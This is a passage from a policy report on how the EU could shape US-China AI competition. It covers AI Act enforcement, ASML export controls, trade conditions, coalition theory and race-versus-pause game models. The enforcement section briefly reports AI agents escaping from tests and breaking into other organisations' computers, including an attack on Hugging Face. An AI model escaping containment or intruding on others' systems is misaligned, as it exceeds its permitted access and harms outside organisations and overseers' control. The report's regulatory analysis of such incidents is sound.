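| Market access | Sales of models to 450 million people | Mainly American developers | Late or missing products, American retaliation | Mixed: many developers signed its code, some withheld products |
| Chipmaking machines | Export licences, through the Dutch government | China directly, the United States through its chip suppliers | Lost sales, retaliation | Good for slowing China, none for the United States |
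| Rules that others copy | Legal texts and experience of enforcing them | Other governments | Low | Weak so far |
| Conditional trade | Import rules and tariffs | Countries that export to Europe | Dearer imports, retaliation | Good for smaller partners |
| Hosting talks | Venues and diplomats | Governments that already want to talk | Low | Good for reaching a deal, poor for keeping it |
| Verification research | Research funds and inspection experience | All parties | Modest | Good in nuclear inspection, untested for AI |
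| Middle-power coalition | Part of a larger market and supply chain | Developers and chipmakers | Shared control | Little so far |

### The AI Act's duties and the Commission's powers

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Each developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with "systemic risks" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

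The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the frontier threshold, so the extra duties can also apply to European developers. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

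Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

- request documents and other information (Article 91 of the Act)
- evaluate a model itself, with access through an interface or to the source code (Article 92)
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93)
- impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

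The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a large developer, losing access to the market could be worse than a fine, because the losses continue until it complies.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a panel of 60 independent scientists and a whistleblower tool that help the Commission. But the Commission has far less money than the companies it supervises. Chatham House puts the budget for implementing and enforcing the Act at €1 billion, while industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion.

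### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, probably because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the requests that weekend.) About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported.

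In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, whether any of these incidents had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

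This case will test how far the Act covers AI development. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks from development. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with the platform Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes.

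Even if the Commission wins, a laboratory could still train a dangerous model and keep it inside its own data centres, with no obligations to the EU until something went wrong. A limit on development would have to cover that conduct. The Act is more useful for incident notification, because it already obliges developers to report serious incidents, which no US federal law does. The EU could therefore learn of an American failure directly from the company responsible. That did not happen in July. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

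### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

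The signatures suggest that leading Western developers would rather accept European safety rules than leave the market. They are weaker evidence that the rules changed anything, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published their own safety frameworks.

Some developers have changed their products worldwide after European action. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. When the service returned a month later, OpenAI had given users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training, but it introduced an age check only in Italy. Other companies have withheld or delayed products. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 models that process images and for Llama 4 excluded European companies and individuals. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American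 ones. These decisions mostly concerned privacy and competition law, so they show how companies can respond to the AI Act more than how they have responded to it.

### When a developer follows EU rules everywhere

The Brussels effect occurs when firms or governments adopt EU rules outside the EU because they find it easier to follow them everywhere. A developer can leave Europe, make a separate European version, or follow the European rule everywhere. It follows the rule everywhere when that costs less than making a separate version and Europe is still worth serving.

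Suppose that a developer earns a profit of 10 in Europe before it pays for compliance. All the figures are illustrative.

| Requirement | Cost in Europe | Cost of a separate version | Cost of applying the rule elsewhere | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra documents | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Comply in Europe only (profit 8.5) |
| Safety training built into the model | 2 | 6 | 3 | Comply everywhere (5) |
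| Long tests before release | 4 | 1 | 20 | Release later in Europe (5) |
| Limit on training | 0 | Impossible | 20 | Leave Europe (0) |

In the last row, a developer that stayed in the European market would lose 10, because the same model cannot exceed the limit for Americans and stay within it for Europeans. A rule that is hard to apply in only one market therefore spreads to others only if developers lose little by complying, which is not true of limits on frontier development.

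Schwab and colleagues summarise a sceptical argument by Christoph (2026), who compares the AI Act with the EU's data protection law. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply with that law, so keeping a weaker system elsewhere made little sense. With AI, companies can keep the same model in every market and change only the paperwork. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose risks may eventually require changes to the model itself.

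The best direct reply comes from Iradukunda (2025), whom Schwab and colleagues also cite. Iradukunda argues that because the Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, signatories would find it too expensive to make a different model for each market. If so, the Code sets a worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it. This argument is persuasive for safeguards that developers train into a model, but less so for filters, monitoring and release dates, which can differ by country.

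Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that governments that might have copied the EU have turned elsewhere. The study by Schwab and colleagues largely supports this when it comes to binding law. They coded the rules of 20 middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. Sixteen addressed at least three of the study's four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

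California came closer with its 2025 law on frontier AI. But Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that its central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. Governments are addressing the same subjects as the EU without copying the duties it imposes. This may still help an international agreement, because many countries would already have officials working on incident reports and evaluations.

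### ASML works differently on China and the United States

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC needs to produce Nvidia's best chips. The EU keeps a common list of sensitive goods, but national governments issue the export licences and can add goods to their own lists. The Dutch government therefore decides what ASML may export, and the Commission cannot order it to grant or refuse a licence.

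In practice, the Dutch government does not decide alone on ASML's exports. Under American pressure, it has not licensed EUV exports to China since 2019, and it has controlled exports of the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, and the United States claims authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. To offer China an EUV machine in return for restraint on AI, the Netherlands would need American consent.

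The Netherlands cannot pressure China by threatening to withhold EUV machines, because China does not receive any. It could still restrict exports of more DUV machines or stop servicing those in Chinese factories. That would be expensive, because China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. China might also retaliate. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

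The controls have slowed China, but they also encourage it to make its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The EU probably has more influence over China's chip supply in the 2020s than it will have later.

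A European threat to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States would have to work through TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which make or could make chips for American developers. The machines these companies already have would keep running for a while, although they need European parts and engineers. Washington could respond by cutting off ASML's supply of light sources or Europe's supply of Nvidia chips. The threat is hard to believe because Europe would suffer quickly, while the American lead would shrink slowly.

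ASML could be more useful as a source of information. The company knows where its EUV machines are because its engineers install and service them. Its records could help inspectors estimate how many advanced chips a country can make and detect undeclared factories. The Dutch government could make access to those records conditional on Europe having a vote in decisions about chipmaking equipment. Neither the United States nor China could easily get this information elsewhere, and Europe could provide it without cutting off anyone's supply of equipment.

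### What American retaliation has achieved

President Trump regards European digital rules as an attack on American companies. His threats have had different results in Canada and the EU.

| Date | What prompted the threat | American response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Canada's digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| September 2025 | EU fine of €2.95 billion on Google | Trump threatened a trade investigation | The Commission did not withdraw the fine |
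| December 2025 | EU fine of €120 million on X | Officials threatened European firms, including Mistral, and barred a former EU commissioner from the country | The Commission did not withdraw the fine |
| July 2026 | EU fine of €890 million on Google | Trump warned of "a very big price" | The AI Office questioned American developers in August |

Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had much more to lose than the EU. But the EU has also made concessions. In August 2025 it accepted a joint statement in which both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", although the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Chatham House lists fear of American retaliation among the reasons the EU has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness.

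American tariffs could cost the EU much more than the fines are worth. The EU sold goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024. An extra 5% tariff on the same sales would come to about €27 billion a year, 30 times the Google fine of July 2026, although American buyers would pay part of it. It would also affect carmakers and drug companies that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments vote in the Council.

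Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a harder test of the EU than the requests for information. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". A small fine that the Commission collected would probably do more for the EU's credibility than a large one it withdrew after a tariff threat.

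### Certification and the climate club

Conditional trade gives countries that meet a standard better access than those that do not. The 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues would apply this to civilian AI by certifying whole jurisdictions. The certifying body would check each government's rules and enforcement, and governments would supervise their own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips and other inputs. Scholefield and colleagues give the plan's suggested threshold as 10²⁴ operations.

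The EU already does something similar in aviation. Since 2006 it has kept a list of airlines that may not fly to Europe, and many are on it because their national regulators supervise them badly. A government can get its airlines taken off the list by improving its regulator. This works mainly on smaller countries, which need European airports more than Europe needs their airlines.

The economist William Nordhaus analysed a more general form of pressure in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to them. In his proposal, club members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content. He simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%.

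Without a tariff, no club that made more than minimal emissions cuts was stable. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not secure full participation, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while a given tariff costs a non-member the same amount whatever the carbon price. By the same logic, trade penalties might persuade a country to accept incident reports or tests but not to give up a chance of winning the AI race.

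| Feature of the climate club | Does it carry over to AI services? |
|---|---|
| Members can exclude outsiders | Yes for hosted models, chips and government contracts; hardly for models that anyone can download |
| Members can measure compliance | Only partly: training compute is measurable, but safety has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon |
| Members gain from the penalty | Often not: a small tariff raises revenue, whereas a ban deprives members of the best models |
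| High participation solves most of the problem | No: one large developer outside the club could cause a catastrophe |
| Outsiders do not retaliate | No: Nordhaus would change trade law to prohibit retaliation, but Washington and Beijing would probably retaliate anyway |

Trager and colleagues' import ban would also be hard to enforce. Engineers, accountants and advertisers increasingly use AI, so customs officers could not tell whether uncertified AI had been used to make a car. Limiting the rule to hosted models and public contracts would make it enforceable but weaker. A uniform tariff would avoid tracing the AI in each product but would cause a wider trade dispute.

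The EU's carbon border levy shows how differently trading partners can respond to conditions on trade. The levy charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for its own carbon market. The following month, the United States instead obtained a promise of "additional flexibilities" in the levy. Conditional trade would therefore probably help the EU bring more countries into an agreement that the United States and China had already accepted, but it is much less likely to make either of them sign.

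### Hosting talks and paying for verification

Hosting talks requires little of the EU. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and two rounds of their 2025 trade talks in Stockholm and Madrid. The host countries did not take part in these bilateral negotiations, so providing a venue does not by itself give a host influence over the terms.

The EU can do more as a mediator. EU diplomats coordinated the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and they later chaired the commission that supervised it. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the EU could not replace the benefits that Iran lost. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company to maintain some trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before it closed in 2023.

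The EU wants a role in international AI governance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the EU was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. It is less likely to succeed as a mediator between the United States and China than it was with Iran, because it is about to investigate two leading American developers and has trade disputes with both countries. It could more easily run technical meetings on questions such as what counts as an incident.

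Bayer thinks the EU should lead in creating a global AI organisation with the narrow aim of preventing catastrophe. She argues that international bodies are effective only when they control a bottleneck, as ICANN does with internet domain names. Since AI has no equally convenient bottleneck, she suggests creating one by law. Companies would register the interfaces through which advanced models connect to other software, and those that broke the rules could lose access. This might help control AI agents on the open internet. But a company can build its own interfaces, and a laboratory that uses a model only internally would not need a registered one.

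The EU has a better precedent for contributing verification research. The European Commission has supported the development of inspection technology for the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1981, and the EU's own nuclear inspectors work alongside the agency's. The EU could use its public supercomputing centres to test the less intrusive methods of inspecting data centres, and invite American and Chinese engineers to try to defeat those methods.

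This would be cheap compared with chips or trade penalties, and it would be hard to portray as an attack on American companies. The main risk is that the results would go unused, because a good method removes one reason to refuse an agreement without making a government want one.

### Can middle powers act together?

Leicht, who thinks middle powers lack both leverage and expertise, adds that the United States and China may see any proposal from them as a plot to catch up. European officials have made this suspicion more plausible. In remarks that also covered safety, Virkkunen said the most important thing was to speed up the creation of Europe's own models so that Europe did not depend on American and Chinese ones. Europe can want independence and still be sincere about safety, but an American negotiator could reasonably ask whether a pause would also give Mistral time to catch up.

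In later work that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Leicht says the EU can no longer regulate foreign technology as it once did, because AI now attracts too much political attention. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI and leave its development alone.

His claim about leverage is too strong if it covers hardware. Besides ASML's machines, advanced AI chips need Japanese chemicals, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. A coalition that included all these suppliers could stop almost anyone from building large data centres, but getting them to act together against Washington would be difficult. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection, and Chatham House says the United States is already organising allies into Pax Silica, a group for supply-chain security and economic advantage. These countries are more likely to help enforce an agreement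 between the United States and China than to force the two to reach an agreement.

Pooling their markets would be less confrontational. In the example above, a developer leaves Europe when a limit on training costs 20 and European sales bring in 10. It would stay if the same rule covered markets worth more than 20. The members could keep different laws but recognise one another's evaluations, so that a developer would have to pass one demanding test instead of several. They could then all refuse any model that failed.

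At present, the EU and its potential partners have little to pool. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Four in five of the institutions had mandates older than the rules on general-purpose AI. However, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers, so the EU's potential partners include poorer countries as well as rich ones.

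Schwab and colleagues offer a more modest defence of middle powers than Bayer does. They accept that these states, acting individually, cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but think they can put in place the systems such treaties would need. Countries could create incident-reporting duties and give their evaluators real powers before anyone agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. This partly answers Leicht, who also wants governments to have simple measures ready for a crisis. If a serious accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing, having reporting offices and trained evaluators already at work in Europe could save negotiators months.

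## Combining the three parties in one model and testing it

In the race model the EU has no move, although its market, its laws and ASML's machines could make racing less attractive. The simplest way to include the EU is as a party that does not race but can impose a penalty, m, on a state that races while the other pauses. This extension is the report's own illustration and uses the same illustrative inputs as the base case.

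### A penalty for racing alone

The penalty lowers the payoff from breaking a pause, so the frontrunner keeps to the pause when

PW ≥ Q[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)] − m

Q is again a state's chance of winning if it races alone. Solving for C, as with side payments, shows that the penalty lowers the state's cooperation threshold by m/(0.15Q). At m = 0.05, the threshold falls by 0.38 for the frontrunner and 0.46 for the laggard.

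| Base case with | Frontrunner's threshold | Laggard's threshold | Lowest C at which a joint pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither incentive | 0.96 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Penalty of 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Side payment of 0.076 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Penalty of 0.05 and side payment of 0.071 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

A penalty makes both rivals easier to hold to the pause, whereas a side payment makes the laggard easier to hold and the frontrunner harder. At C = 1.5, no side payment could sustain a pause by itself. With the penalty in place, the laggard needs only 0.029 and the frontrunner would pay up to 0.122, so a side payment between those amounts could sustain the pause.

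The penalty has no effect once both states are racing, so the unilateral thresholds do not change and a joint race remains stable at any C below 6.45. The EU could help protect a pause that the United States and China had already agreed on, but it could not end a race between them.

A penalty that affects only one rival is less useful. If the EU could impose a penalty of 0.05 on only one of them, the best side payment would bring both thresholds to 1.32, whichever rival was penalised. But the United States would have to pay China 0.049 if the penalty applied to China and 0.099 if it applied to the United States. The EU's most usable means of pressure is market access, which mainly affects American developers, so it would require the larger American concession.

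The size of m is also a problem. If a safe win were worth $10 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, a penalty of 0.05 would be $500 billion. For a developer with a turnover of $100 billion, the AI Act's largest fine for breaching its rules on general-purpose models would be $3 billion, which would lower China's threshold by less than 0.003. Only much larger measures, such as closing several large markets or cutting off chipmaking equipment, could come near 0.05.

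### When the EU would use it

The EU needs its own joining condition, because acting costs it something. It acts if

q × 0.15 × C(EU) > cost of acting

Here q is the chance that the EU's action turns a joint race into a joint pause, 0.15 is the risk that a pause removes, and C(EU) is the harm the EU expects from an uncontrolled system, in the same unit as the other parties' costs. The condition is slightly too strict because it sets the EU's share of AI's benefits to zero, and the EU would probably gain something from a safe system built elsewhere.

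The thresholds give a rough value for q. If the frontrunner is worried enough to pause, a penalty of 0.05 changes the outcome only when the laggard's C is between 1.77 and 2.22. If the laggard's C is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5, the chance of that is about 9%. This is a maximum, because the two rivals might still race out of mistrust.

Suppose C(EU) is 2. The expected benefit of acting is then 0.09 × 0.15 × 2, or 0.027. If enforcement and lost services cost the EU 0.01, it acts. If the United States also retaliates with tariffs that cost the EU 0.03, the total cost of 0.04 exceeds the benefit and the EU does not act. It would then act only if q were above 13%, which would require a larger penalty or better evidence that China is close to its threshold.

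The EU's threat is harder to believe because the EU would carry it out only after a state had begun to race. By then, punishing that state would cost Europe money and might not stop the race, so a rival may expect the EU to back down. A law that triggered the penalty automatically would be more convincing than a promise to decide once the race had begun.

### Coalitions that hold together

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem for decades, because no authority can force a country to cut its emissions. They call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

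In models with identical countries and no extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join an agreement. With the quadratic cost and benefit functions that most of this literature uses, the maximum is four, however many countries there are. Agreements stay small because countries free-ride, leaving emissions cuts to others, which Nordhaus's climate club is also designed to prevent. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share a resource.

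FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which involved just four countries, as a success. But having few parties does not guarantee full cooperation. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, shows that the number of countries able to sustain it depends on the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are few for others.

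The United States, China and the EU also differ widely. Grabisch and colleagues model four unequal countries, three that suffer from pollution and one that does not. Their combined earnings would be 27.8 if all cooperated and 23.7 if none did, yet the coalition always shrinks to two of the three affected countries. The unaffected country leaves because it gets 3.08 inside the full coalition and 4.50 outside it.

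If the penalty for leaving is at least 1.424, nobody leaves the full coalition. But the full coalition forms only about 19% of the time, because once two vulnerable countries have joined, the third prefers to stay out. A penalty for leaving can thus keep members in without attracting new ones. The same may be true of the draft agreement of November 2025, which would make a departing state give up its large chip clusters.

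If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other would probably start racing, which would bring back the danger. If the EU left, the United States and China could keep the agreement going, and Europe would be safer without accepting any duties. The EU is therefore the party most tempted to free-ride.

### Each pair and all three

The penalty model from the discussion of inspection offers a first test. With its illustrative inputs, honest membership is worthwhile only if the agreement covers more than 36% of frontier capacity. The assumed shares of this capacity are 75% for the United States, 15% for China, 5% for the EU and 5% for everyone else.

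| Members | Capacity covered | Payoff to an honest member | Would the pause hold in the race model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 90% | 0.43 | Yes, if both are above their cooperation thresholds |
| United States and EU | 80% | 0.35 | Only if the American C is above 6.45 |
| China and EU | 20% | −0.13 | Only if the Chinese C is above 11.28 |
| All three | 95% | 0.47 | Yes, and at a lower C if the EU imposes its penalty |

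An agreement between the United States and the EU easily passes the coverage test but leaves out China, the one state able to overtake the United States. China would still be racing, and the United States would pause only if it were worried enough to do so alone. A modeller therefore has to check who is outside an agreement as well as how much capacity it covers. Only the two agreements that include both the United States and China pass both tests, which supports the decision in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to begin with a coalition led by those two states.

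Adding the EU to that pair raises coverage by five points, which is worth only 0.04 to each member. The EU would contribute to a pause mainly through the penalty.

Whether the EU would join depends on how much of the benefit reaches outsiders. Let g be the share of the value of membership that a state enjoys without joining. The EU gets 0.47 inside the agreement and 0.72g outside it, so it joins only if g is below about 66%. If complying cost the EU 0.05 instead of 0.20, because it has no frontier developer to restrain, the limit would rise to 86%. Most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe reaches everyone, so g could well be above the limit. The agreement would then need benefits that only members receive, such as a vote on standards or early access to models.

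Grabisch and colleagues cite a similar result for climate agreements, where large coalitions of unequal countries are stable only if some members contribute little. A long list of members is therefore poor evidence that an AI agreement restrains any of them.

### Changing the inputs

A result from one set of inputs is only an example, so the next step is to vary the inputs one at a time. The table gives the lowest C at which a joint pause can hold, assuming both states have the same C. Each row uses the side payment that makes the two thresholds equal.

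| Inputs | Neither incentive | Penalty of 0.05 | Side payment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (Δ = 0.05, W = 1) | 2.22 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| No gap (Δ = 0) | 1.59 | 1.18 | None needed | 1.18 |
| Wide gap (Δ = 0.2) | 3.56 | 2.68 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Without incentives, a wide gap makes a pause much harder to hold, but with a side payment of about 0.16 it makes a pause easier to hold, and both thresholds are about 0.72. A laggard that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cheats, so each 0.01 it receives lowers its threshold by 0.18 and raises the frontrunner's by only 0.07. However, the payment is twice as large as in the base case, or $1.6 trillion at the earlier illustrative value. Whether a large American lead helps or hurts an agreement therefore depends on whether Washington would pay.

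Each party's own C matters more than any other input in the table. Closing a wide gap lowers the required C by about 2, reducing W to 0.7 by about 1, and the EU's penalty by less than 0.5. Governments' own values of C could differ by much more. A government that expected something like a serious industrial accident might put C at 0.5, while one that feared extinction might put it above 10.

Which government's C matters more depends on whether payments are possible. Without them, each state has to exceed its own threshold, and the laggard's is higher. With the EU's penalty and a side payment of any size, a joint pause can hold when

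0.55 × C(frontrunner) + 0.45 × C(laggard) ≥ 1.12

A worried state can then pay a less worried one to make up the difference. If the United States put C at 2 and China put it at 0.5, a US payment to China of between 0.14 and 0.19 would be enough. But 0.14 is $1.4 trillion at the same illustrative value, so in practice the less worried state's C is the input to estimate most carefully.

### Why a lead in months does not fit

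The gap, Δ, poses a different problem because it has no unit. In June 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the American lead on 1 January 2027 to be between 1.9 and 2.3 months, depending on the benchmark. That forecast cannot go into the formula because it is in months, and dividing it by 12 to get a small number would be meaningless.

Experts can instead estimate P, the chance that the United States wins if both countries pause, and Q, the chance that it wins if it races while China pauses. The formula for the frontrunner's cooperation threshold uses no other information about the contest.

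The answers can greatly change the result. In the base case, racing alone raises the American chance from 62% to 88%. Experts might instead think it would rise only to 70%, because skipping precautions saves little time. If China's odds improved in the same proportion, China's threshold would be 0.24 instead of 2.22, and even a mildly worried government would keep to a pause. The advantage from skipping precautions is thus nearly as important as C, and it would be much easier to study.

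Some assumptions are built into a model's structure, so changing its numbers cannot test them. Roussel and colleagues point out that their race ends when one state builds superintelligence, although the loser might go on to build its own. If both rivals eventually built systems that each carried an independent 15% risk, the total risk would be 28%. They also suggest adding a third choice, continuing development with more precautions, which they expect to be rational in some circumstances. A government might well prefer that to either a pause or a race.

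### Running the model on past decisions

A modeller who already knows a decision can easily find inputs that explain it. In a fair test, the modeller uses only information available before the decision and produces a probability before looking at the outcome.

Some past decisions are too easy to predict to be a useful test of the model. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this did not amount to a formal agreement. Neither country had much to gain from letting an AI system launch its missiles, so almost any model would have predicted the agreement. Its timing is a better test, because a model containing only payoffs would not explain the months of resistance that preceded it, as reported in GZERO Media's *China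 says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip is harder to predict. A model in which China always wants more computing power would have predicted large purchases, but the Chinese government discouraged them. The United States' refusal to sign the Paris text in 2025 is also a useful test, because the text required almost nothing.

The Brier score, a simple way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the party agreed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model had given the United States a 90% chance of accepting the nuclear statement, 40% for the Paris text and 70% for the incident channel. Its score would be (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.09, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%. Three decisions are far too few to separate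 skill from luck, but the exercise does show where a model goes wrong.

The most important prediction can't be tested against past decisions, because the United States and China have never agreed to verified limits on AI development. A model that correctly predicts buy-in for statements and hotlines may still be wrong about inspections.

### Forecasts and expert surveys

The best example of a test done in advance comes from climate diplomacy. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Paris*, published their forecasts before the final round of talks on the 2015 Paris agreement and later compared them with the text. They divided the talks into 13 issues, such as who should pay for climate finance, and placed the possible outcomes of each on a scale from 0 to 100. For 16 countries and groups of countries, they estimated which outcome each party preferred, how much the issue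 mattered to it, how flexible it was and how much influence it had. They estimated the parties' positions from 185 documents and interviews with negotiators.

The researchers put these estimates into two models. In the Exchange Model, parties give way on issues that matter less to them in return for support on others. In the Predictioneer's Game, they put pressure on each other. The researchers also surveyed 38 experts. The experts' combined predictions were significantly more accurate than those of individual experts, while the two models did not differ significantly from each other. In 2009, the Exchange Model had correctly identified two issues that would block a comprehensive agreement in Copenhagen.

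The same method would suit an AI agreement. One scale might run from no reporting of incidents to inspectors inside data centres, and another from no EU vote to an equal one. But the survey would need a better mix of experts. In the Paris study, 82% of respondents came from the group "Western Europe and others", which includes the United States, and an AI survey with few Chinese respondents would provide little information about Beijing's position. Sprinz and colleagues also had to assign each party a single position, which leaves out the senators and ministries that can block an agreement at home.

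The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project that asks professional forecasters to estimate the chance that particular confidence-building measures between the United States and China will succeed. These measures are steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Asking about each measure separately is more useful than asking whether the two countries will cooperate on AI.

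Public forecasts show how much the wording matters. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers whether the United States and China will both sign such a treaty, while its *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers whether both will be parties to one.

| By | Both sign (January 2025) | Both are parties (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
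| 2030 | 35% | 19% |
| 2035 | 59% | 30% |
| 2040 | 71% | 40% |

Together, the answers imply that a treaty signed by both countries has little more than an even chance of having both as parties by the same date. That is plausible given the need for 67 votes in the Senate. But the forecasts were made in different months, and only 19 people answered the question about signing.

Estimates for stricter agreements are lower. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance of an agreement between the two countries to limit frontier AI development before 2029. In March 2026, a thinly traded Manifold market, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, gave a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033. Both estimates predate the September summit. If a model gives 60% for verified limits by 2029, its author should be able to explain what the forecasters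 have missed. The forecasters could be wrong, but a gap that large more often comes from a mistake in the model.

### People and language models as players

In a human exercise, former officials and other experts play the three parties and negotiate. Each team could receive private instructions about how much it fears losing control and who can block a deal at home. The organisers would then run the same scenario several times, changing one input, such as whether the EU can impose a penalty. If teams agreed on a pause equally often with and without the penalty, that would be evidence against the model.

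Exercises can also reveal moves that the modeller left out, such as signing a vague text to gain time or linking AI to a dispute over tariffs. Their weaknesses are that they are run only a few times and that the stakes are low, since a retired diplomat who gives up a lead in an exercise does not have to defend that decision to Congress.

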